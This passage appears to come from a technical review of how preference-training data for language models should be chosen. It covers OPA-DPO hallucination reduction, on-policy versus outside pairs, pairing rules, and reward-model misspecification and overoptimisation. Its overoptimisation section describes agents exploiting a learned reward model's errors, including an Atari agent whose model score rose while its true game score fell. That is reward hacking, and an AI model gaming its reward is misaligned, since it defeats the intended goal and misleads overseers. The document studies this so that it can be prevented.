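Yang and colleagues leave the corrected responses as they are and change the policy. Their method, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO), trains image-reading models to hallucinate less, in four steps:

1. The policy answers questions about a set of images.
2. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, checks each answer sentence by sentence and corrects errors with as few changes as possible.
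3. The policy goes through two epochs of supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answers and on reference answers from the dataset.
4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which also serves as the reference policy.

According to the method section, half of the fine-tuning data consists of corrected answers and the other half consists of the dataset's reference answers. The abstract calls the data "original and expert-revised" responses, and "original" could be mistaken for the policy's own uncorrected answers. Those are used only as the rejected responses in step 4, paired with both the corrected and the reference answers.

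The DPO loss in step 4 has two extra terms. One rewards the model for assigning a good answer a higher likelihood with the intact image than with 30% of its pixels masked. The other penalizes the model for lowering the likelihood of the chosen responses.

Yang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 4,800 examples. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained a hallucination on AMBER and on Object HalBench, which checks descriptions for objects that aren't in the image.

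| Training | AMBER, 7B | Object HalBench, 7B | AMBER, 13B | Object HalBench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 55.7 | 31.8 | 51.0 |
| DPO stage only | 22.6 | 23.0 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 31.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 16.3 |

Fine-tuning before DPO cut the hallucination rate by roughly half compared with DPO alone. Some of that reduction comes from training on correct answers. If each stage removed the same proportion of hallucinations with or without the other, the rates on AMBER would be 15.1% for the 7B model and 18.5% for the 13B model. The actual rates were 11.6% and 12.8%. On Object HalBench, the rate was lower than an estimate calculated the same way for the 13B model, but slightly higher for the 7B model. These results are reasonable evidence that fine-tuning makes the later DPO more effective, although the experiment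 has no control that gives DPO the same amount of extra training.

The results also compare well with those of RLAIF-V, an earlier method that uses only the policy's own responses. RLAIF-V used 16,000 examples and left the 7B model with hallucination rates of 16.2% on AMBER and 16.0% on Object HalBench. It did better than the newer method on MMHal-Bench, where 38% of its answers contained hallucinations, compared with 45%. According to Yang and colleagues, its weakness is that both responses in a pair may contain the same error, which an expert can correct but a comparison between them can't.

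The trained models became more cautious and left out some true details. AMBER also measures the share of an image's objects that a description mentions, which fell from 51.6% to 47.9% for the 7B model. DPO caused the drop, since coverage after fine-tuning alone was 52.8%. The 7B model's accuracy on the hardest part of POPE fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because it answered "yes" less often, including when "yes" was correct.

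Ren and Sutherland found that fine-tuning on chosen responses can also make their likelihood fall faster during later DPO training. The extra term for the chosen responses guards against this. When Yang and colleagues removed the term, the share of the 7B model's AMBER answers that got stuck repeating themselves rose from 0.6% to 6.7%.

### Does this change the data or move the range?

OPA-DPO changes both the data and the policy's likelihood range, in separate steps. First, GPT-4V makes small corrections to the policy's answers. Most of a corrected answer is still the policy's own text, so it is probably closer to the policy than anything GPT-4V would have written from scratch. Fine-tuning then moves the range to include the responses, without changing them further.

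Yang and colleagues checked this on 200 heavily corrected answers. Plain DPO hardly changed the average log-probability of their tokens, while fine-tuning followed by DPO raised it substantially. Nearly all of the change in the 7B model happened during fine-tuning, before DPO began. The per-token KL divergence on these answers averaged 0.276 between the fine-tuned model and the original, but only 0.025 between the final model and the fine-tuned one.

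They take this as evidence that the KL penalty prevents plain DPO from reaching the corrected answers. A simpler explanation is that DPO started with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, twenty times smaller than the $2\times10^{-5}$ used for supervised fine-tuning, so it would have moved the model less in any case. The gradient in supervised fine-tuning also doesn't shrink as early as DPO's does.

A developer who moves the range by fine-tuning and also uses a likelihood threshold has to score responses with the fine-tuned model, because many of the corrections would still fall below the threshold under the original model. The rejected responses also need to be rescored. They were on-policy for the original model, and fine-tuning may have made some of them unlikely.

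The KL penalty also now measures distance from the fine-tuned model instead of the original. For the 7B model, the final divergence from the original was 0.371 per token, compared with 0.039 after plain DPO. A developer who chose $\beta$ to keep the policy close to an original model that had passed its safety tests would lose that protection.

The approach depends on the corrections being right. Yang and colleagues note that GPT-4V sometimes hallucinates in its feedback. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the policy to imitate those errors, and a later likelihood check won't catch them because fine-tuning has brought them into range too.

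## When pairs from the policy help and when outside pairs do better

Nearly all of a policy's own responses pass a likelihood threshold, because developers calibrate the threshold on them. But passing helps only if the responses are worth learning from. If a policy writes mediocre answers, it may learn little new from the better of two samples. Other models' responses are usually less likely under the policy, but they may be better than anything it would write, or contrast with each other more clearly.

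Earlier evidence favoured the policy's own samples. Later papers often cite *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) for this conclusion. But Mistral-Base learned more from Qwen2.5-72B's full responses than from its own. Sun and colleagues found more such exceptions, including a model that did better with outside pairs at first and with its own pairs afterwards.

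### Two rounds of training

They trained each model with two consecutive rounds of DPO. The pairs in each round came either from UltraFeedback or from the policy itself, which makes four possible sequences. The model from the first round was both the starting point and the reference policy for the second. In an on-policy round, the current policy wrote two new responses to each UltraFeedback prompt.

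UltraFeedback's original labels came from GPT-4. Sun and colleagues relabelled every pair with PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model that compares two responses, so that the same model labelled both sources. They set $\beta$ to 0.01 and trained for one epoch per round.

Of the three main models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already had supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, while Zephyr (a Mistral 7B model) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) had only had supervised fine-tuning. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

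| Training pairs | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Outside | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| Own | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Outside, then outside | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Outside, then own | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| Own, then outside | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| Own, then own | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

Llama-3 gained more from its own pairs at every stage. In the first round, Zephyr gained 12.65 points from outside pairs and 5.58 from its own. After the outside round, its own pairs added 12.51 points, while more outside pairs added 3.00. Zephyr reached 33.28% when trained on outside pairs and then its own, but 22.22% in the reverse order.

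The Phi-2 results are weak evidence. If each comparison were a simple win or loss, a 6% win rate over AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the two sources never differ by more than 1.8 points when training starts from the same model. Sun and colleagues also tested two other models, and outside pairs did better from every starting point for both. Qwen2.5-1.5B's win rate rose from 5.41% to 9.27% after two rounds of outside pairs and to 5.75% after two rounds of its own, while Pythia-6.9B's stayed below 3% throughout.

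A higher win rate may partly reflect a judge's preference for elaborate answers, which the length correction may not remove. One AlpacaEval prompt asks for an appropriate word to complete "She was wearing a ____ dress." Before preference training, Zephyr answered "Red". After the training sequence with the highest score, it gave ten numbered suggestions with a sample sentence for each. A judge may prefer the second answer, even though the prompt asked for one word.

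### Could the results refute the two-stage hypothesis?

Sun and colleagues explain the results by dividing preference training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the policy has learned little about what the judge rewards and rarely samples a good response, so it needs diverse pairs. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already samples decent responses and gains more from high-quality pairs. On this account, Llama-3 was in the fine-tuning stage throughout, Phi-2 never left the injection stage, and Zephyr moved from injection to fine-tuning during its round of outside pairs.

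The paper assigns a model to a stage by checking which pairs helped it more, so no result could contradict the hypothesis on that basis alone. But the paper also proposes a boundary test that a developer can run before training, and the test's predictions can turn out wrong. For each of 2,000 prompts, the test takes two responses from the policy and two from the outside dataset, and PairRM compares each policy response with each outside one. If the outside responses win more often, the developer should train on outside pairs.

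The test comes from an argument about an ideal distribution $\pi_G$, whose probabilities match the judge's preferences:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

A source of responses is a good stand-in for $\pi_G$ if it ranks responses in the same order as the judge. Sun and colleagues assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other source's. Under this assumption, counting a source's wins measures how often it agrees with the judge. They checked the assumption for the policies, which gave their own response the higher probability in 84% to 97% of comparisons. They couldn't check it for UltraFeedback, because its responses didn't come from a single model with known probabilities. Shorter answers also tend to have higher whole-response probabilities, which may account for part of the result.

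The boundary score is the share of comparisons that the policy's responses won. The paper's table caption gives the formula the other way round, but only this reading fits its algorithm and conclusions. Llama-3 scored 0.62 at the start, 0.66 after training on outside pairs and 0.69 after training on its own. Phi-2 stayed between 0.23 and 0.25. Zephyr started at 0.40 and rose to 0.66 after training on outside pairs, or 0.58 after training on its own.

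Over five models and three starting points each, the test picked the better source 14 times out of 15. A developer who always trained Llama-3 on its own pairs and every other model on outside pairs would also have been right 14 times. The real evidence for the test therefore comes from Zephyr, the only model whose better source changed. The test detected the change after the round on outside pairs. After the round on Zephyr's own pairs, it wrongly picked Zephyr's own pairs again, which added 5.46 points, while outside pairs added 8.52.

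Sun and colleagues attribute this miss to the low quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons with UltraFeedback's in a separate evaluation. But the boundary test had already compared the two sources, and Zephyr had won 58%. The separate evaluation replaced PairRM with GPT-4 Turbo and compared a randomly picked response with UltraFeedback's *chosen* response, which is harder to beat. The miss still counts against the hypothesis because the judge and the comparison were changed after the prediction failed.

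They also tried SLiC-HF, an older preference-training method. The test was right in eight of nine cases. In the other, it favoured Llama-3's own pairs after a round of training on outside pairs, but training the model on its own pairs cut the win rate from 28.88% to 12.66%. They estimate that the test takes about 3% as much compute as an epoch of training, and a developer can use it without accepting that training has two stages.

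### Better responses or more varied pairs?

The boundary test compares quality, but a control experiment on Zephyr is evidence against the simpler hypothesis that a policy learns more from whichever source writes better responses. Sun and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to every prompt, labelled the pairs with PairRM and trained Zephyr on them. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama-3 response to UltraFeedback's chosen response 59% of the time.

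Despite their quality, these pairs took the untrained Zephyr only to 13.53%, almost the same as its own pairs (13.70%) and far below UltraFeedback (20.77%). After a first round on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 pairs took Zephyr to 29.32%, compared with 33.28% for its own pairs and 23.77% for further training on UltraFeedback.

Both outside datasets were off-policy for Zephyr, so the source alone can't explain the first-round gap, and the difference in quality would predict the opposite result. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to diversity, by which they mean the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair. In their plots, this difference fluctuated widely for UltraFeedback and stayed close to zero for Llama-3's pairs. It is similar to the measure Diwan and colleagues use for filtering, and it doesn't capture variety of topic, style or opinion. The difference can be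 large just because one response is longer.

UltraFeedback's pairs are also built differently. Each prompt has four responses from several models. The chosen response is the one GPT-4 rated highest, and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three. Each Llama-3 or Zephyr pair, by contrast, is two samples from one model. UltraFeedback's pairs therefore probably differ more in quality, which would make the labels more reliable and give an untrained policy a clearer training signal. Isolating the effect of diversity would require comparing single-model and multi-model pairs with the same quality gap.

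### An outside model that was weaker than the policy

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, concluded that the gains from preference training require on-policy data, the opposite of Sun and colleagues' conclusion. They trained EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B in seven European languages. For each of 20,000 prompts per language, they sampled 64 responses from the policy and scored them with a public Skywork reward model. They then ran DPO with $\beta=0.1$, either on one language at a time or on all seven together.

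The researchers tested outside data by training EuroLLM-9B on pairs made from aya-3B's responses. The table shows the change in EuroLLM's average score on EuroEval, a collection of tests of knowledge, reading and language understanding.

| Language tested | Own pairs, one language | aya-3B pairs, one language | Own pairs, all languages | aya-3B pairs, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
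| German | +1.0 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | −1.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | +3.6 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.7 |

EuroLLM's own pairs did better in 10 of the 14 comparisons, with an average gain of 0.55 points against 0.14 for aya-3B's pairs. These differences are small enough that a single test can produce them. The 3.6-point gain in Italian comes mostly from one knowledge test, where the score rose from 52.6 to 62.0. Without Italian, both sources have an average gain of 0.18 points in one-language training. The advantage of aya-3B's pairs in Danish also comes almost entirely from one test, on word meanings.

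Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that the gap comes from the source of the data, not its quality, but their comparison doesn't hold quality fixed. aya-3B has a third as many parameters as EuroLLM, and its responses had lower average rewards in every language. It also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM, so its 64 candidates were presumably more alike and offered less to choose from. Training on weaker, more uniform responses would probably help less even if likelihood made no difference. They also claim that the effect appears whichever model supplies the outside data, but they tested only one outside model on one policy.

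The choice of $\beta$ may also contribute to the disagreement with Sun and colleagues, who used a value ten times smaller. A smaller $\beta$ makes it easier to learn from unlikely chosen responses.

The source of the responses mattered much more in supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring ones than in DPO. In one-language training, EuroLLM lost an average of 0.8 points when it was fine-tuned on its own best responses and 4.7 when it was fine-tuned on aya-3B's. DPO on aya-3B's pairs did almost no harm. A likely reason is that both responses in each pair share aya-3B's general weaknesses, which largely cancel when the loss compares them. The supervised runs also used a learning rate 40 times higher, which would have moved the policy further regardless of the source.

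On the Danish tests, training on a fixed set of EuroLLM's own pairs raised the score by about 0.6 points, while sampling new pairs throughout training left it within 0.2 points of where it started. If closeness to the current policy mattered most, the new pairs should have helped. However, that version drew only 16 candidates per prompt, and Zhang, Basirat and Elliott describe the result as suggestive. They suspect that optimising against live reward-model scores amplifies the reward model's errors.

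### Choosing badly among the policy's own responses

A developer with 64 on-policy responses still has to decide which two to pair. The obvious choice is the best against the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that this isn't ideal. They recommend keeping the highest-reward response as the chosen one but taking the rejected one from about two standard deviations below the mean. *CROCO* uses the same rule. If $R(x,y)$ is the reward and $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for prompt $x$, then

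$$y_w=\arg\max_y R(x,y),\qquad y_l=\arg\min_y\big|R(x,y)-(\mu_x-2\sigma_x)\big|$$

If the rewards follow a normal distribution, only one or two of 64 responses will fall below $\mu_x-2\sigma_x$, so the rule picks the worst response or one very close to it. The rule matters more when one response is an extreme outlier. Suppose 63 responses have rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the last is nonsense with a reward of −15. The mean of all 64 is then −0.23 and the standard deviation is 2.1, so the target is about −4.4. The nearest response is the worst of the ordinary ones, at roughly −2.3. The rule therefore skips the nonsense, which the policy is probably already unlikely to produce, and uses a more typical bad answer as the rejected response.

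The number of samples also affects the contrast. Under a normal distribution, two random samples differ in reward by 1.1 standard deviations on average. With 64 samples, the chosen and rejected responses under this rule differ by about 4.3. Sun and colleagues made each of Zephyr's on-policy pairs from only two samples. Weak pairing may therefore partly explain Zephyr's poor first round, which doesn't necessarily show the most that on-policy data could have achieved. According to Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, the benefit of extra samples levels off at around 60 in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues.

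A pair with a large reward gap can still be poor training data. In one of EuroLLM's examples, a prompt about a safety-related subject, every response shown was a refusal, and the highest-scoring one differed from the others mainly in suggesting ethical alternatives. Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of refusals could make a model refuse less often, and a large reward gap wouldn't reveal this problem.

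### Good responses that the data leave out

No pairing rule can select a response that the policy never sampled. If a policy writes a particular kind of good answer once in a thousand attempts, two samples will include one 0.2% of the time, and 64 samples will include one 6% of the time. If it writes such an answer once in a million attempts, even 64 samples will almost never include one. Outside data can supply the answer. This is the coverage argument, and it is the main reason to worry about discarding chosen responses that are unlikely under the policy.

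*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version. The paper states in Theorem 4.1 that if the distribution supplying the pairs gives a high-reward response zero probability, a gradient descent step on the DPO loss leaves the policy's probability of that response unchanged. In a companion result, a response with nonzero probability under that distribution becomes more likely under the policy if it beats its alternatives more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and less likely if it beats them less often.

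In the proof, training can adjust each response's log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, separately. If a response is missing from the training data, the derivative of the loss with respect to its log-ratio is zero, so that log-ratio does not change.

Real policies don't work that way. For one thing, their probabilities must add up to one. In the earlier three-token example, the step that favoured the second token over the third also cut the first token's probability from 0.70 to 0.47. Neural networks also share parameters across responses. For a small learning rate $\alpha$, one step changes the log-probability of any response $y$ by approximately

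$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\approx-\alpha\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\big\rangle$$

Whether or not $y$ is in the data, this is zero only if the two gradients are orthogonal. Ren and Sutherland observed such changes in responses outside the training pairs.

The theorem, taken literally, therefore doesn't hold for language models. But the loss still has no term that directly changes the probability of a response missing from the data, so that probability can change only as a side effect of updates to other responses. This may be enough if the data contain a similar response, such as the same solution in different words. It is much less dependable for a kind of solution that doesn't appear in the data at all.

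Every response is within the support of a policy's own distribution, unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens. In practice, the condition about support therefore depends on whether a good response turns up in a finite dataset.

Another of their theorems describes the optimum instead of a single step. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

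$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ doesn't depend on the response. A response that is three times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones gets an implicit reward of $\log 3$, about 1.1, plus the constant. For a response that appears in neither group, the ratio is zero divided by zero. The loss then doesn't determine how likely the response should be, which is a more accurate description of missing coverage than a probability that stays fixed.

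### Does the chosen response matter more?

Pan and colleagues argue from this formula that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. The formula doesn't establish this, since $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ have equal and opposite effects in it. Their experiments are better evidence for the claim. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT on UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt.

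When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Changing the rejected response had less effect: with the best response always chosen, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. It was highest when the lowest-ranked response was rejected, so the advice to avoid using the very worst response as the rejected one doesn't seem to apply to every dataset.

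Improving the chosen response while holding the rejected one fixed also widens the gap between them, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly constant, while widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. This is good evidence that quality matters apart from contrast, at least as measured by a reward model and a judge with similar preferences. But they ranked responses by reward and didn't match them for likelihood, so the better chosen responses may also have differed in likelihood under the policy.

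They also looked at what happens when the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy supplies all the rejected ones. With a small $\beta$, every pair's weight stays close to one half, and the average downward push is proportional to

$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The updates from the policy's own samples cancel on average, leaving approximately supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. This kind of DPO reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses.

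This may help explain why Wang and colleagues had poor results when they paired a stronger model's chosen response with the policy's rejected one. Much of that training would have been imitation of the stronger model. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott cite the same theorem to explain why their refreshed pairs did badly, but the theorem doesn't apply to their experiment, because the chosen responses also came from the changing policy.

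Pan and colleagues found that mixing a small share of rejected responses from the policy into otherwise outside data helped. With good chosen responses, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share raised it to 39.2%. With poor chosen responses, the same shares raised it from 25.8% to 27.7% and 27.4%. Scores on school mathematics problems improved slightly in both cases, but with the good chosen responses, scores fell by about two points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true. A developer with strong outside responses may therefore not need to take all its data from one source.

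### Separating likelihood from quality

The comparisons above changed several properties of the data at once. The table shows the quality of the outside responses relative to the policy's own and the contrast between the two responses in a pair. The results are from AlpacaEval 2 after the first round of DPO, except in the last row, which gives the average over the 14 EuroEval comparisons.

| Policy and outside source | Outside quality | Contrast in outside pairs | Result |
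|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, UltraFeedback | Higher | Larger | Outside better by 7.1 points |
| Zephyr, Llama-3 | Probably higher | Similar | Own better by 0.2 points |
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | Lower | Larger | Own better by 6.3 points |
| EuroLLM, aya-3B | Lower | Probably smaller | Own better by 0.4 points |

Outside pairs did clearly better only where they had both better responses and more contrast. Four comparisons are too few to establish a rule. Still, likelihood poorly explains the difference between the two UltraFeedback rows. In the check by Sun and colleagues, the policy's own response was likelier than the outside one in 89% of comparisons for Zephyr and 91% for Llama-3. Although these rates were similar, the outside responses helped one model far more than its own responses did and helped the other far less.

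That check records only which response was likelier, not by how much, so we can't use it to estimate how many UltraFeedback responses would fail a threshold set at the 95th percentile of the policy's own perplexities. Zephyr's result is compatible with a likelihood filter if most of them would pass, but if most would fail, the filter would have removed the data that helped Zephyr most in its first round.

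A direct test would split one outside dataset into pairs that pass the threshold and pairs that fail. It would match the two groups for prompt type, length, reward of the chosen response and reward gap, then train the same policy on each. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* comes close by selecting likely and unlikely responses from the same source model, although selecting on likelihood can also change the quality of the responses.

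The test should include a policy with more than 9 billion parameters, because none of these three studies did. A stronger policy has fewer outside models to learn from and produces good responses more often, so on-policy pairs may become more useful relative to outside pairs as models improve.

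## How a reward model fails outside its training distribution

When a separate reward model is trained on preference pairs, the policy's responses drift away from those in the pairs during reinforcement learning. A likelihood threshold on the pairs therefore also affects how the reward model scores responses that the policy only starts writing later.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose a single number $a$, such as the amount of detail, describes each response, and the response's true reward is $4a-a^2$. The reward rises from 0 at $a=0$ to a peak of 4 at $a=2$, then falls to 0 at $a=4$ and −5 at $a=5$. The reward model can only fit a straight line.

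If the training responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, least squares gives the line $3a+\tfrac16$. Within that range, the line is never off by more than 0.17. At $a=5$, it predicts about 15, but the true value is −5.

If the training responses are spread evenly from 0 to 4, the best-fitting line is flat, at about 2.7. The error at $a=5$ shrinks from 20 to less than 8, but the line now gives responses at 0 and 1 the same score, although their true rewards are 0 and 3.

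Over any range, the slope of the best-fitting line equals the true slope at the midpoint. A policy that writes responses between 0 and 1 therefore gets the right direction from the narrow data. But nothing in those data would reveal the error at 5, and the line would look almost perfect when tested on new responses between 0 and 1.

Real reward models learn from comparisons instead of numerical scores. With Bradley-Terry preferences, the slope would still be close to 3 on the narrow range, and it would still be zero on the wide range because the true reward is symmetric around 2.

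### When the choice of pairs affects only precision

The example depends on the reward model being linear. A reward model that could fit any quadratic would recover $4a-a^2$ from unlimited data between 0 and 1, so it would also predict the reward at 5 correctly.

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the truth, and covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs. If the model class contains the true reward and the data identify it, the choice of training pairs doesn't change the reward function that the model approaches with more data. Even if the model class contains the true reward, the data may not identify it. Responses at three different values of $a$ identify a quadratic, but responses at two values leave infinitely many that fit equally well.

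The choice of pairs still affects precision, sometimes greatly. Suppose we fit a quadratic to 1,000 measurements of the reward, each with noise of standard deviation 0.5. If the measurements are taken at values of $a$ between 0 and 1, the prediction at $a=5$ has a standard error of about 4.3. If they are taken between 0 and 4, the standard error is about 0.11. More data would bring both errors towards zero.

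It isn't obvious whether a neural reward model fails because it is misspecified or because its training data don't identify the reward. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true human reward generally lies outside the model class. The Bradley-Terry assumption gives some support to this, since no reward model of any size can reproduce circular preferences. A network with billions of parameters may be flexible enough to fit any reward function, but it would then need data from each region to determine its scores there. The two failures look much the same when the dataset is finite, with accurate scores near the training responses and arbitrary ones far away.

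### Overoptimisation and the KL penalty

A policy trained to maximise the reward model's score, $3a+\tfrac16$, would keep increasing $a$. The true reward would rise until $a=2$ and then fall while the score kept rising, which is known as overoptimisation.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an early example from Atari games. The researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. During training, the score the model gave the agent rose while the actual game score fell sharply. The model's training data had come from an earlier agent, and the new agent learned to exploit the model's errors.

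With language models, checking for the same divergence would normally require human judgements throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) introduced a cheaper setup, which Ackermann and colleagues describe and use. A large "gold" reward model labels the pairs in place of people, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the smaller model. Researchers can then score the policy with the gold model at any point and see where the two models' scores diverge.

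The KL penalty limits overoptimisation by keeping the policy near the reward model's training data. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the resulting optimum as an exponential tilt of the reference policy, by a factor of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ for a learned reward $\hat r$. In the straight-line example, suppose the reference policy draws $a$ from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1/12, the same as for the uniform distribution from 0 to 1. The best-fitting line stays the same, and the tilt moves the mean to $0.5+0.25/\beta$ without changing the variance.

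| $\beta$ | Mean of $a$ after training | Reward model's score at the mean | True reward at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.167 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 16.7 | −8.3 |

The reward model's score rises all the way down the table, so it can't be used to decide where to stop. A developer needs a separate measure of quality to choose $\beta$, because too strong a penalty also does harm, as the first row shows.

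The tilt can also magnify an error in how the reward model scores responses that the reference policy rarely writes. Suppose the reference policy writes some odd kind of response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates that kind by one point compared with everything else. At $\beta=0.1$, the tilt multiplies its share by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so it makes up about 2% of the trained policy's responses. If the reward model overrates it by two points, it makes up nearly all of them. Few preference datasets would contain enough of these responses to correct the error.

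Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that a weak penalty can still be the better choice. They trained Qwen3 models to write stories with online DPO, in which the current policy writes two new responses to each prompt and a judge model picks the better one. They tested five values of the penalty coefficient $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.002, and the smallest gave the best stories according to a larger gold judge with 32 billion parameters. The peak Elo rating was over 1,100 at $\beta=0.002$, versus under 400 at $\beta=0.1$. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

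Training may have stopped before these policies passed the peak. Raychev and colleagues say the experiment, which used 40,000 prompts, doesn't establish a safe distance from the reference policy.

### Why more of the same data doesn't help

Ackermann and colleagues explain overoptimisation as covariate shift under misspecification. Call the policy that wrote the training pairs $\pi_1$ and the current one $\pi_i$. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward-model parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs from $\pi_1$, and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest expected loss on pairs from $\pi_i$. Writing $\mathcal L_i$ for the expected loss on pairs from $\pi_i$, the definition of $\theta^*$ gives

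$$\mathcal L_i(\theta^\circ)\ \ge\ \mathcal L_i(\theta^*)$$

Under misspecification, the two sides are generally equal only while the policy is still $\pi_1$. More pairs from $\pi_1$ bring the fitted parameters closer to $\theta^\circ$, which is the wrong target. In the straight-line example, more data between 0 and 1 would bring the estimated slope closer to 3, but the slope should be −1 for a policy that now writes responses between 2 and 3.

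An estimate is inconsistent if it doesn't approach the right value even with unlimited data. The policy's updates depend on the reward model, so an inconsistent reward model generally makes them inconsistent too, and training may not reach the best policy however long it runs.

### Reweighting the old pairs

One remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses. That is expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old pairs and give each one an importance weight in the reward model's loss:

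$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the chosen response is now three times as likely as before and the rejected one is half as likely, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The prompt distribution and the judge's verdict cancel from the ratio because neither depends on which policy wrote the text. With unlimited data, minimizing the weighted loss gives $\theta^*$.

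Weighting can only change how much each existing pair counts. If the training data ran from 0 to 4 and the policy had moved to between 1 and 2, weighting would exclude the data outside that range and recover the correct slope of 1. But if the data stopped at 1, there would be no pairs in that range to weight. A language model gives every response some probability, which satisfies the theory's requirement, but a finite dataset may still contain no pair similar to what the policy now writes.

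The paper's error bound shows the price of large weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted estimate $\tilde\theta$ satisfies

$$\mathcal L_i(\tilde\theta)-\mathcal L_i(\theta^*)\ \le\ 4W\,\mathfrak R_N+W\,C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $W$ is the largest weight any pair can have, and $C$ is the largest loss. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_N$ measures how well the model class can fit random labels, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. Both terms are proportional to $W$, so if $W$ is ten times as large, keeping the second term the same requires a hundred times as many pairs.

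Ackermann and colleagues trained on 278,496 pairs. With that many pairs, a maximum loss of 5 and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is 0.03 when $W=1$, 0.26 when $W=10$ and 26 when $W=1{,}000$. At $W=1{,}000$ the term exceeds the largest possible loss, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Weights can easily get this large. If the log-likelihood of each response in a pair rises by 10 during training, the pair's weight is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million.

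They also derive an upper bound on how much worse an unweighted reward model can do, and this bound doesn't shrink to zero as the data grow. A positive upper bound doesn't prove that the gap is positive, but the gap is positive in the straight-line example.

### Retraining in stages

In theory the reward model needs new weights after every update to the policy, which would cost far too much. Ackermann and colleagues instead alternate long stretches of policy training with occasional refits:

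1. Fit the reward model to pairs from the first policy.
2. Train the policy with reinforcement learning for 100,000 samples.
3. Compute new weights for the original pairs and fit the reward model again.
4. Reset the optimiser and the value function, an auxiliary network that estimates the expected reward.
5. Continue training the policy, with the KL penalty now measured from the policy at the end of the previous stretch.

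The penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. If the new reward model is most accurate near the current policy, the penalty should keep the policy close to that point. Refitting the reward model more often gave worse results, possibly because the value function needs about 20,000 samples to become accurate after each reset.

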